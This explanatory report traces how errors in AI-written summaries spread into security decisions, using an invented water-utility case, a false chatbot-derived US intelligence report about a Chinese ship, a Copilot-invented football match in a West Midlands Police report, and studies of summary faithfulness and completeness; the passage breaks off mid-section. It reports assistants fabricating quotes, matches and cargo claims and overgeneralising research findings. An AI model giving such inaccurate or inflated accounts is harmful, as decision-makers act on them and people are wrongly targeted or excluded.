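# How errors in AI summaries spread into safety and security decisions

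## What an AI summary is and how it reaches a decision

An AI summary is a shorter text that an AI model writes from one or more sources. A source is the document, record or witness that a claim first comes from, such as a satellite image, a police officer's notebook or a company's account of how someone broke into its network. A summary of many sources is a digest. Intelligence officers, police, network defenders, scientists and AI safety teams (the people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour) now read some of their material as AI summaries, and some of them act on it without opening the sources. False AI output has already entered security decisions, including one at West Midlands Police in England and one involving a report about a Chinese ship.

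### The route from source to decision

In an invented example, a water utility lets its engineers control the pumps from home through a remote-access program. One afternoon, a security company publishes a three-page advisory on break-ins at eleven other utilities. Its investigators write that the attackers got in through version 4 of that program at two of the utilities, but that they could not tell how the attackers got in at the other nine. The utility runs version 4, and its manager has to decide whether to cut off remote access that night, which would mean sending engineers out to the pumps.

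The utility's software first collects whatever it can reach (advisories, news, bulletins, the utility's own logs) into a folder of documents. Missing information is hard to notice at this stage because nothing in the folder marks the gap. From a page behind a login, the software gets only a menu and a headline. It may miss a table posted as an image entirely, and a correction published the next morning comes too late to be included.

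Extraction turns the documents into a list of claims. A claim is one statement that someone can check on its own, such as "attackers used version 4 in two of the eleven break-ins". Extraction tends to drop the context of a statement: who made it, how sure they were, and whether the next sentence partly retracted it. Losing a single word, such as "not", can reverse a claim. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 401 professionals about threat intelligence, meaning reports on attackers, their methods and their traces that defenders use to protect computer systems. SANS Institute's press release *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) gives 57% as the share of programmes that do not track their own maturity over time. SOCRadar's *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026), a blog post by one of the survey's sponsors, gives 57% as the share that do. At least one of them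 is wrong, and a reader would need the full survey to find out which. People made this kind of mistake long before AI summaries existed, and there is no sign that AI caused this one.

Next, the model condenses the claims into a few sentences. Many systems extract and summarise in a single pass, so there is no list of claims to inspect. The utility's summary reads: "Attackers are breaking into utilities through version 4 of the remote-access program. Users should install the vendor's patch." The first sentence is an overgeneralisation, a claim broader or firmer than its source, because it presents two cases out of eleven as a pattern. Leaving out the nine unexplained break-ins is an omission, the absence of a fact that the decision depends on. If most attackers had some other way in, cutting off remote access may not keep them out. The patch is a fabrication, a claim that no source contains,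 since the investigators never mentioned one. Many people call this a hallucination.

The software then merges this summary with others into a digest. Suppose the others include summaries of a news article and a government bulletin, both based on the same advisory. The digest now has "three sources" for version 4. The merger has lost the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it along the way. Without that record, two repetitions of the advisory look like independent confirmation.

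Most organisations then want the result in a standard format, such as an intelligence template, a police form or a record that a firewall can load. Software converts the digest into a completed form, and any information that has no field on the form is lost. A finding such as "two of eleven, the rest unknown" has to be entered as low, medium or high confidence, and because there appear to be three sources, the software enters "high". The completed form looks exactly like one that an analyst spent a week on.

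The manager gets the form at five o'clock. She combines it with what she knows about her own network and decides what to do. Much of the remaining doubt disappears at this step because remote access can only be on or off, so her action can't show how certain she was.

Finally, the utility archives the digest, the form and a note of the decision. The archived record is searchable, but it often lacks the label identifying the text as model-written and the correction that someone made by telephone. Six months later, another model searches the archive for attacks on remote-access software, retrieves the form and uses it as a source, so the claim about version 4 now appears to have the utility's backing as well.

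Scientific archives also contain a lot of AI-assisted text. In *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, Monnerat (2026) describes an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 89% of open-access papers from December 2025 in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers, had signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. The researchers inferred this from shifts in word frequency, which cannot distinguish grammar corrections from arguments written by AI, so the figure does not measure error. The signs were more common in discussion sections (68%), where authors interpret their results, than in methods sections (32%). An AI summary of recent biomedical papers is therefore often based on text that AI has already helped write or edit.

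### Faithful, true and relevant

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source. A faithful summary of a false source is still false. Faithfulness is therefore separate from whether the source is right, and both are separate from whether the claim matters to the decision. People who have checked one of the three often believe they have checked them all.

In simplified form, the advisory says that attackers get in through version 4 and that version 5 is safe. The water utility can make a mistake on either point alone.

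Suppose the advisory is correct and the utility runs version 4, but the model swapped the version numbers in its summary. The manager reads that version 4 is safe and leaves remote access on, and the attackers get in. The only error is in the summary's faithfulness to the advisory, and anyone who opened the advisory would have noticed it within a minute.

Suppose instead that the summary matches the advisory word for word, but the investigators misread their logs and the attackers actually came in through the office e-mail. The manager cuts off remote access and sends out the vans while the e-mail system stays exposed. She could not find the error by comparing the summary with the advisory, and would need other evidence, such as a second investigation or the logs themselves.

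Or the investigators are right and the summary is faithful, but the utility moved to version 5 in the spring. Everything the manager reads is then true but gives no reason to cut anything off. To notice this, somebody has to know what runs on the utility's machines, and that may not be in any document the software collected.

A support checker, a program that judges whether a source supports a claim, deals only with the swapped numbers. Even there, it usually works in one direction, going through the summary sentence by sentence and looking for support in the source. This finds fabrications and overgeneralisations, but finding omissions requires starting from the source and looking for what the summary lacks.

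Few teams can check everything, so it matters which claims they check. A decision-bearing claim is one that would change the decision if it were false. For the manager, "attackers get in through version 4" is clearly decision-bearing. "The attacks began in March" is not, because she would cut off access whether they began in March or in May. But whether a claim is decision-bearing depends on the decision. The next morning, when her staff must decide how far back to search the logs for intruders, the March date is the claim to check.

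### Who uses them, and how much

In one of the better-documented uses, staff at the Department of Defense now use AI to draft some of the reports that the US Congress requires. The department had to write about 500 of these reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to figures from Congress's auditors cited in Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) gives the original account of one case. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference in April that an understaffed team owed Congress a report, and that he told them to use GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial chatbots, and do the best they could. He said they came back about a week later and called it "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders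 cannot check it against its sources, and the judgment of its quality comes from the team that produced it.

At a June event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said an employee can load all the papers into the system and have it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He was illustrating what people might do with the tool, and he cited no measurement. Rogelberg's article makes the claim a little firmer, saying that, according to Michael, the technology has cut the time for these reports "exponentially". The article quotes Michael's words straight afterwards, so readers can see the difference, but few AI digests include the original words for comparison.

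Use of the portal has grown fast. Michael counted 80,000 AI users in the department in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, out of about 3.5 million people. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal alongside Google's Gemini at the end of August. It is unknown how many of the 1.5 million users read or write summaries that feed a decision, and one of Michael's examples of use was writing a job description. Congressional staff, at the receiving end, also have chatbots, and some told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the tools occasionally invent bills.

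Among intelligence agencies, the CIA has publicly gone furthest in using AI. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that would sort incoming material and help draft key judgments, the conclusions at the top of an assessment that officials may read first. A later article, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), describes the report as written without humans, but Defense One's account of the speech leaves open whether a person checked the text.

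Summarising is the leading use of AI in threat intelligence. The SANS survey found 45% of organisations using AI in this work, and SOCRadar gives a figure of 56% for summarising and report writing, higher than for any other task. SOCRadar does not say what the 56% is a share of, but it is presumably the organisations that use AI, or those plus the ones that plan to. In security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks, SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) puts the use of AI or machine-learning tools at 79%, a category much wider than summaries. Only 36% had built the tools into a defined workflow. Many of the others presumably have no rule for who checks the output or when.

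Researchers have taken to AI at least as readily. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, nearly half of more than 10,400 respondents said they often use it to gather information and to edit (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed OpenAI's usage data rather than survey answers, covering over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up by asking for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. This figure doesn't measure how often they checked the output, because a scientist who opens the cited paper in another window leaves no trace in the chat.

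Figures for police and AI safety teams are harder to find. Safety teams read much of the same research literature as other scientists, and incident reports much like those of network defenders, so the figures for scientists and network defenders are at best a rough guide to safety teams.

### The case for using them

Teams use AI summaries because there is more material than people can read. Michael spoke of 50 years of satellite imagery that human analysts have to go through. According to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. Most formal threat-intelligence teams in the SANS survey have fewer than four full-time staff. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600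 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI.

Often the alternative is that nobody opens the document, so it is unfair to measure every AI summary against the work of a careful analyst with plenty of time. Human summaries also contain errors. The argument is strongest for triage, where the summary only helps a person choose what to read. A false alarm then wastes the few minutes it takes to open the source. If the summary misses a warning, the document stays unread, as it would have anyway, unless the team has stopped sampling the documents itself because it trusts the software to do so.

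It is much weaker where the summary replaces reading that people used to do. Someone spent at least part of those 200 hours reading the papers behind the report to Congress, and in the five-hour version that person may not look at them. Some of the saved time also has to go into checking. Codreanu and colleagues found substantial demand among scientists for ways to verify AI output. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. Without such metrics, it is difficult to tell whether a team has saved the hours or shifted them to whoever finds the mistakes.

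At the Hudson event, the moderator asked Michael about hallucinations. Michael replied that there are risks in everything, that the department has written policies and guardrails, and that 50,000 people had taken an hour's training with Google. That is about one in thirty of the users he had just counted. He also compared the tool to a web browser, which staff can misuse and which the department has rules for. Such rules govern what an employee may ask for, but they do not help an employee who makes a proper request and receives a false answer.

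## Two security decisions based on false AI output

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship. The warning was false, and the analyst who wrote the report had got it from a chatbot. About six months earlier, West Midlands Police in England had defended a ban on visiting football fans in a document that cited a match that never took place. The false reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

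The public knows far more about the football case than about the ship case. The chief inspector of constabulary, who reviews police forces for the government, gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, and a parliamentary committee questioned the chief constable twice. The ship story comes from a single CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on four unnamed sources.

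### The Chinese ship

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an analyst at special operations command who had intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, the list of what it carries. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Its answer misidentified the cargo.

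It is still unclear what kind of error this was. The chatbot may have fabricated the nuclear link. It may have overgeneralised, for instance by describing a part with both civilian and nuclear uses as a weapons component. Or it may have accurately repeated a false claim from one of the documents. This last explanation is less likely because CNN's sources blame the chatbot, but nobody has published the question it was asked or its answer. The software combined secret and public material into one conclusion, so readers could not tell which kind of material supported it.

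The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely within the military. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The water utility's form in the invented example had the same effect.

All four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, according to the CNN paragraphs reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's guess about how China would have reacted, though CNN's reporters also thought that an operation against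 a Chinese ship could have led to armed conflict.

Just before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had made it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation stopped. The accounts leave out what prompted the closer look. The military may always check the underlying intelligence before troops board a foreign ship, which would be a working safeguard, though a very late one. Or it may have no such check, and was lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious that day.

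CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders have only the sources' word that the report was false. Ornedo (2026) reports in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may be small.

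The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. After the story came out, a Defense Department official told Ornedo that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and that "we do not comment on specific intelligence reports". Other outlets repeated the story within a day, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they credited CNN and added no new witnesses. The outline is probably right, given four sources and no denial, but the details are thin enough that much could still change.

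A check by the analyst would have worked best, after the chatbot answered and before the report was formatted. The analyst needed to ask which document identified the cargo as nuclear, and then open it. The manifest alone could not have settled the matter, because a smuggler was unlikely to list nuclear parts on it. But if the manifest did not support the claim, another source had to, and without one the analyst should not have sent the report. The officials who stopped the operation seem to have done roughly this check, but with planes already in the air, when it was harder to tell that a check was needed. They learned that AI had been involved only by digging, so the report evidently carried no label that they had noticed.

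#### Was it the model or the military?

In CNN's account, the chatbot's error was the entire basis for the operation. There is no sign that commanders were looking for a reason to board a Chinese ship, so it is hard to say that the organisation accepted the claim because it was convenient. But the claim was alarming, and during a war, alarm may be just as effective at making people act before they check.

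The organisation still had a part in it, because one analyst's wrong answer spreads only when other people pass it on. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had released an AI Acceleration Strategy, meant to make the military an "AI-first" force. Schuler writes that the strategy covers AI support for decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. It also aims to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. Hegseth promised in a speech to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some of these barriers are pointless, but others, such as requiring a second analyst to read the sources before a report goes out, can catch errors.

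The department also has principles for responsible AI, which require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and make personnel responsible for using their judgment. The report was not traceable in any useful sense, because its readers did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. One of CNN's sources said that AI lets people reach a bad idea faster. The sources also said that adoption is decentralised, that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

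None of this shows that the strategy caused the false report, although the headline on Ornedo's article suggests it did. Nobody has connected this analyst's use of a chatbot to the January document, and analysts might well have been using chatbots anyway. The lack of a common standard is a stronger criticism. It would explain how the report could pass from reader to reader without anyone having to open the source. But the public doesn't know whether the analyst's own unit had a rule requiring analysts to check the source, which this analyst ignored.

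Outsiders heard about this report because somebody checked it in time and other people then talked to reporters. A false report that nobody checked would not have reached the news, so this case does not show how often this happens.

### The football ban in Birmingham

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened a Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises on event safety after hearing from the police and other bodies. The police had real reasons to worry. According to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), they received intelligence in early September of strong tension in the city, including a call among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. They rated this intelligence as high-confidence.

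The police nevertheless planned at first for the visiting fans to come. According to the chief inspector's letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the force held a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. After the call, and after reading official Dutch reports on the disorder, the force turned against admitting the away fans. Nobody recorded the call, and the West Midlands officer on it turned handwritten notes into an e-mail and disposed of the originals, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

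What followed took less than three weeks, and the order of events matters:

- **7 October:** Officers briefed the advisory group in person. Cooke judged the main briefing to be free of material errors, apart from a colleague's remark about how many Palestinian flags had burned in Amsterdam.
- **8 October:** The gold commander, the officer in overall charge, wrote to recommend that the group review whether away fans should attend.
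- **9 October:** The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for the force's preference.
- **10 October:** The gold commander replied with a letter that contained false claims about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.
- **16 October:** After another oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors, the group advised that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.
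- **24 October:** The group met again, following heavy public criticism. For this meeting the silver commander, who led the planning of the operation, had written a much fuller report, and it included the imaginary match.

The chair said the group would rely on the new report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group met again on 3 November, but the ban stood, and Villa played Maccabi without away fans.

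#### The eight inaccuracies

Cooke's letter lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match. An interviewee from the force said it came from Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris |
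| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not the areas where Muslims live |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down. Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
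| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver. Fans damaged other vehicles, which may have been empty |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee, which reported about a month later, had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also started with a Copilot query. It did not publish that evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which of the other seven rows are AI errors and which are human errors. The figure of 5,000 officers, at least, seems to be a human error. The chief constable later called it a "professional assumption", and the Dutch commanders remember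 giving that number for Paris. Many readers would assume a chatbot had moved the number from one city to another, because that is a typical chatbot mistake.

The West Ham line has no obvious slant, but the other seven all make the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. If carelessness had been the only problem, some errors should have gone the other way, such as an omitted assault. Cooke gave only a selection of the inaccuracies, so the seven are not a fair sample. Still, they fit Cooke's finding that confirmation bias influenced both what the police told the group and how strongly they said it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports a view one already holds. The Committee agreed with Cooke's finding. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation.

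The force also overgeneralised about the views of local Jews, though neither inquiry mentions AI in connection with this error. Before the decision, it consulted the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews. The charity's representative warned that he did not speak for Jews in Birmingham, but the report of 24 October still listed "Jewish communities" among the local groups with great concern about the match.

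The errors spread beyond the report. An officer told Cooke that the force had taken its key media messages from the report, and someone leaked it to the press.

#### The denials to Parliament

On 1 December, the Home Affairs Committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he told the Committee that the force had found the cause, that it did not use AI, and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to apologise and confirm that the source was Copilot.

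The Committee concluded that the chief constable had not intentionally misled it. It saw evidence that officers had used Copilot without authorisation and had not at first told him. By 6 January the use of AI was known within the force, but nobody had told him, and he was relying on a note about it. The Committee still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because its members had asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

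The police force gave three different origins for one sentence in six weeks. Its denials went wrong in much the same way as the report, although no chatbot wrote them, as far as anyone knows. Somebody summarized what the force believed in a note, and a senior officer repeated it without checking with the person who had run the search. If the report had listed the source of each claim, he could have answered the question at the first hearing.

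Guildford has since retired. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, opened an investigation in January. The acting chief constable apologised to members of the Jewish community. The Committee's own recommendations cover rebuilding trust, transparency and attention to detail in the force, challenging the police more in advisory groups, keeping elected politicians off those groups, and giving football matches of national significance a special status. None of them is about AI, although the Committee knew about Copilot when it wrote them.

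#### How much of the ban depended on Copilot

The false AI output probably had little influence on the decision of 16 October. The West Ham match cannot have affected it if the group first heard of the match eight days later, and neither Cooke nor the Committee places the match in an earlier briefing. By 8 October, the UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body, was telling the Home Office that the working assumption was "no away fans". The gold commander's letter, with its AI-sourced claims, came two days later.

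The false claims about Amsterdam are harder to dismiss. According to the unit's later review, the force's assessment of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for the ban, and Copilot's output contributed to that assessment at some stage. Cooke also thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, even though the oral briefing of 16 October left them out. How much the query influenced the decision depends largely on when an officer ran it, and neither inquiry gives a date. A query in September could have helped turn the force against the away fans, whereas one after 8 October would only have supplied arguments for a preference the force already had. The wording of the query also matters, because a question such as "What violence did Maccabi fans commit in Amsterdam?" invites a one-sided answer from a chatbot, as it would from a search engine.

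Without Copilot's claims, the police would still have had the threats in Birmingham, the likely protests and a real remark by the Dutch police that they never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. (The Dutch later explained they had meant the confrontation between the fans and local people, not only the fans' behaviour.) The group would most likely have made the same decision on 16 October. Copilot's contribution may have mattered more on 24 October, when the group could have reversed its decision but had a longer and more damning report in front of it.

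The failure in Birmingham was therefore mainly organisational. The force settled on a recommendation first and produced much of its written justification afterwards, because the chair kept asking for it. People in that position need supporting facts quickly and are not inclined to doubt the ones that help. The Committee thought the advisory group made this worse by accepting the recommendation on very little evidence and then giving the police the chance to strengthen their case.

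But Copilot did add a match that never took place. An officer looking through a list of fixtures for Maccabi's last match in Britain could have picked the wrong one, but would not have found an invented one. Copilot provided an opponent, a competition and a date, and in a police report those details suggest that somebody has looked the match up. Without a chatbot, a force with the same bias would still have exaggerated what happened in Amsterdam, but it would probably have got Maccabi's fixtures right.

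The invented match was also the easiest error to catch. Anyone could have checked it against a list of results in about a minute before it went into the report. For the claims about Amsterdam, the force already had the official Dutch reports, and an officer who compared the draft with them would have seen that the person in the water was a Maccabi fan. The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure whose job includes validating and grading incoming material, but some of the material never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group could have challenged the report when it met on 24 October, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record, but the Committee found that it did too little to test the police's evidence. Journalists at The Sunday Times eventually checked details in the leaked report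 with the Dutch police. Their article appeared on 23 November, more than two weeks after the real match.

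## How a single summary goes wrong, and how often

The West Ham match in the Birmingham police report was a fabrication, the kind of error people most often associate with AI. But a summary can also be wrong when every fact in it comes from the source, if it connects those facts incorrectly or leaves out a crucial one. These errors are harder to notice than fabrications, and probably more common.

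### Seven kinds of error

Most of the real examples below come from BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In that study, journalists from the BBC and other members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The overgeneralisation example comes from *InFi-Check* by Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in accurate text to test whether software could find them. Two other examples come from the invented water utility.

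| Error | Example | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Perplexity quoted a Birmingham City Council spokesperson on a refuse strike. The quote is not in the cited article, and the BBC could not find it anywhere else | The whole source |
| Wrong name or number | The advisory says version 4 and the summary says version 5 | One passage of the source |
| Reversed relation | ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder investigation after a court had cleared the convicted man. They had done so while his appeal was under way | One passage of the source |
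| Overgeneralisation | "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew" | One passage of the source |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the nine break-ins that investigators could not explain | The whole source |
| Wrong attribution | ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a minister's description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair" | One passage of the source |
| Outdated fact | Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006 | The date of the source, and often a newer source |

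A reader who has only the summary can notice when it contradicts itself or conflicts with something they already know. One Copilot answer did both when it named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. A summary that has no numbers and puts everything in the present tense may have lost limits that the source stated. But the source may have been just as vague, so the wording is only a reason to check the source.

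With the source open, some errors take seconds to find and others take an hour. A reader can check a name, a number or a speaker by finding the right passage. Fabrications take longer because the reader has to confirm that the claim appears nowhere in the source, and an omission may turn up only when somebody reads the whole source with the decision in mind. Even a full reading can miss an outdated fact. Copilot's article was presumably correct in 2006, so the claim matches its source but is wrong today.

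Searching a source for a keyword can miss errors that reading it would catch. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited mentions tariffs and fentanyl, but it presents the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Someone who searched the page for "fentanyl" would have found the word and might have stopped checking.

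Bai and colleagues sort errors into six types, including wrong entities, reversed logic and added information. They do not include omission, because their method, like most support checkers, checks the summary sentence by sentence.

### Two scores for one summary

To measure faithfulness, researchers split a summary into claims and test each one against the source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

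faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

The matching measure for omissions, completeness, starts from the other end. Someone lists the important facts in the source, preferably before reading the summary, and counts how many survive:

completeness = important facts that the summary contains ÷ all important facts in the source

Suppose the utility's summary makes ten claims, and an analyst finds ten facts in the advisory that matter to anyone running the remote-access program.

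| Claim in the summary | In the advisory? | Important fact in the advisory | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security company published the advisory | Yes | Attackers broke into eleven utilities | Yes |
| It concerns utilities | Yes | The break-ins began in March | Yes |
| Attackers broke into eleven of them | Yes | Attackers used version 4 at two utilities | Yes |
| The break-ins began in March | Yes | Investigators don't know how they got into the other nine | No |
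| Engineers use the program to control pumps | Yes | Six of those nine did not have the program | No |
| They can use it from home | Yes | The two utilities had kept the default password | No |
| Attackers used version 4 at two utilities | Yes | A new password locked the attackers out | No |
| Many utilities run version 4 | Yes | The attackers deleted logs older than ten days | No |
| The investigation is continuing | Yes | At one utility they stayed after it cut off remote access | No |
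| The vendor has released a patch | No | The investigation is continuing | Yes |

The summary scores 90% for faithfulness and 40% for completeness. A manager who reads it will probably cut off remote access and send out engineers, whereas one who reads the advisory might change the password without sending anyone. Deleting the sentence about the patch would raise faithfulness to 100% without restoring any of the six missing facts. A summary that said only "A security company published the advisory" would also score 100% for faithfulness, but 0% for completeness.

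In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored eight models, the newest from 2024, on the faithfulness and completeness of their summaries. The models summarised 150 documents, including news articles, government reports, medical papers and meeting transcripts. Human annotators checked each sentence of a summary for factual errors (faithfulness), then checked which of the important facts the summary contained (completeness). In English, the three commercial models averaged 87% for faithfulness and 52.5% for completeness.

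Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same for faithfulness, at 87% and 86%, but 37% and 55% for completeness. A team that chose between them on faithfulness alone might have picked Gemma 2, whose summaries left out far more.

The annotators scored each sentence, so 87% faithfulness means that a ten-sentence summary had more than one faulty sentence on average. They agreed less about whether a sentence was faithful (0.58) than about whether a fact was in the summary (0.79), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Small differences in faithfulness scores between models may therefore mean little.

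Low completeness is not always a defect, because a summary has to leave out most of its source. The score depends on who decided which facts were important. In this study, an AI model proposed the facts, using categories such as "recommendations" and "financial info" for government reports, and three models voted on them, but the facts were not chosen to inform an actual decision. A security team that wants to know whether its summaries keep what it needs would have to draw up its own list, starting with the claims its decisions depend on.

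### Overgeneralisation in summaries of research

Readers can easily accept a sentence as supported when it is only slightly broader than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked specifically for this error in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest from early 2025. The summaries covered 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

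The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

- stated a result about whole categories, without a quantity or a specific group ("parental warmth is protective")
- put the result in the present tense
- recommended an action

They then compared how often the summaries and the originals contained such conclusions. One original reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams. The summary by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

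Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the count rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. They also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and this raised the count for most models. DeepSeek went from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. A team cannot assume that an instruction to be accurate helps until it has tried the instruction on its own model.

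Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this work because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested, produced 40 generalised summaries, only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly from the abstracts.

The researchers compared the AI summaries with human ones from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarise new papers for other experts. It had covered all 100 full articles. The human summaries did not contain significantly more generalised conclusions than the articles, but summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these AI summaries as in the human ones.

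The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of the human summaries had been generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI summaries at about 55%, less than three times as many. The gap is still large, but the Journal Watch writers set a high standard for comparison. University press officers, who have reasons to make a result sound important, might have done no better than the models.

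The counts also mix serious changes with trivial ones. One original said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and the summary said coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Most readers would act the same way on either sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so their figures measure how often models broaden a conclusion. The share of misleading summaries must be lower. But in security work, even a change of tense can matter. If a summary changes "attackers used version 4" to "attackers use version 4", the manager could mistake a description of two break-ins for a prediction about tonight.

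### Answers about the news

The BBC/EBU study tested a harder task than summarising, because the assistants had to find their own sources. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

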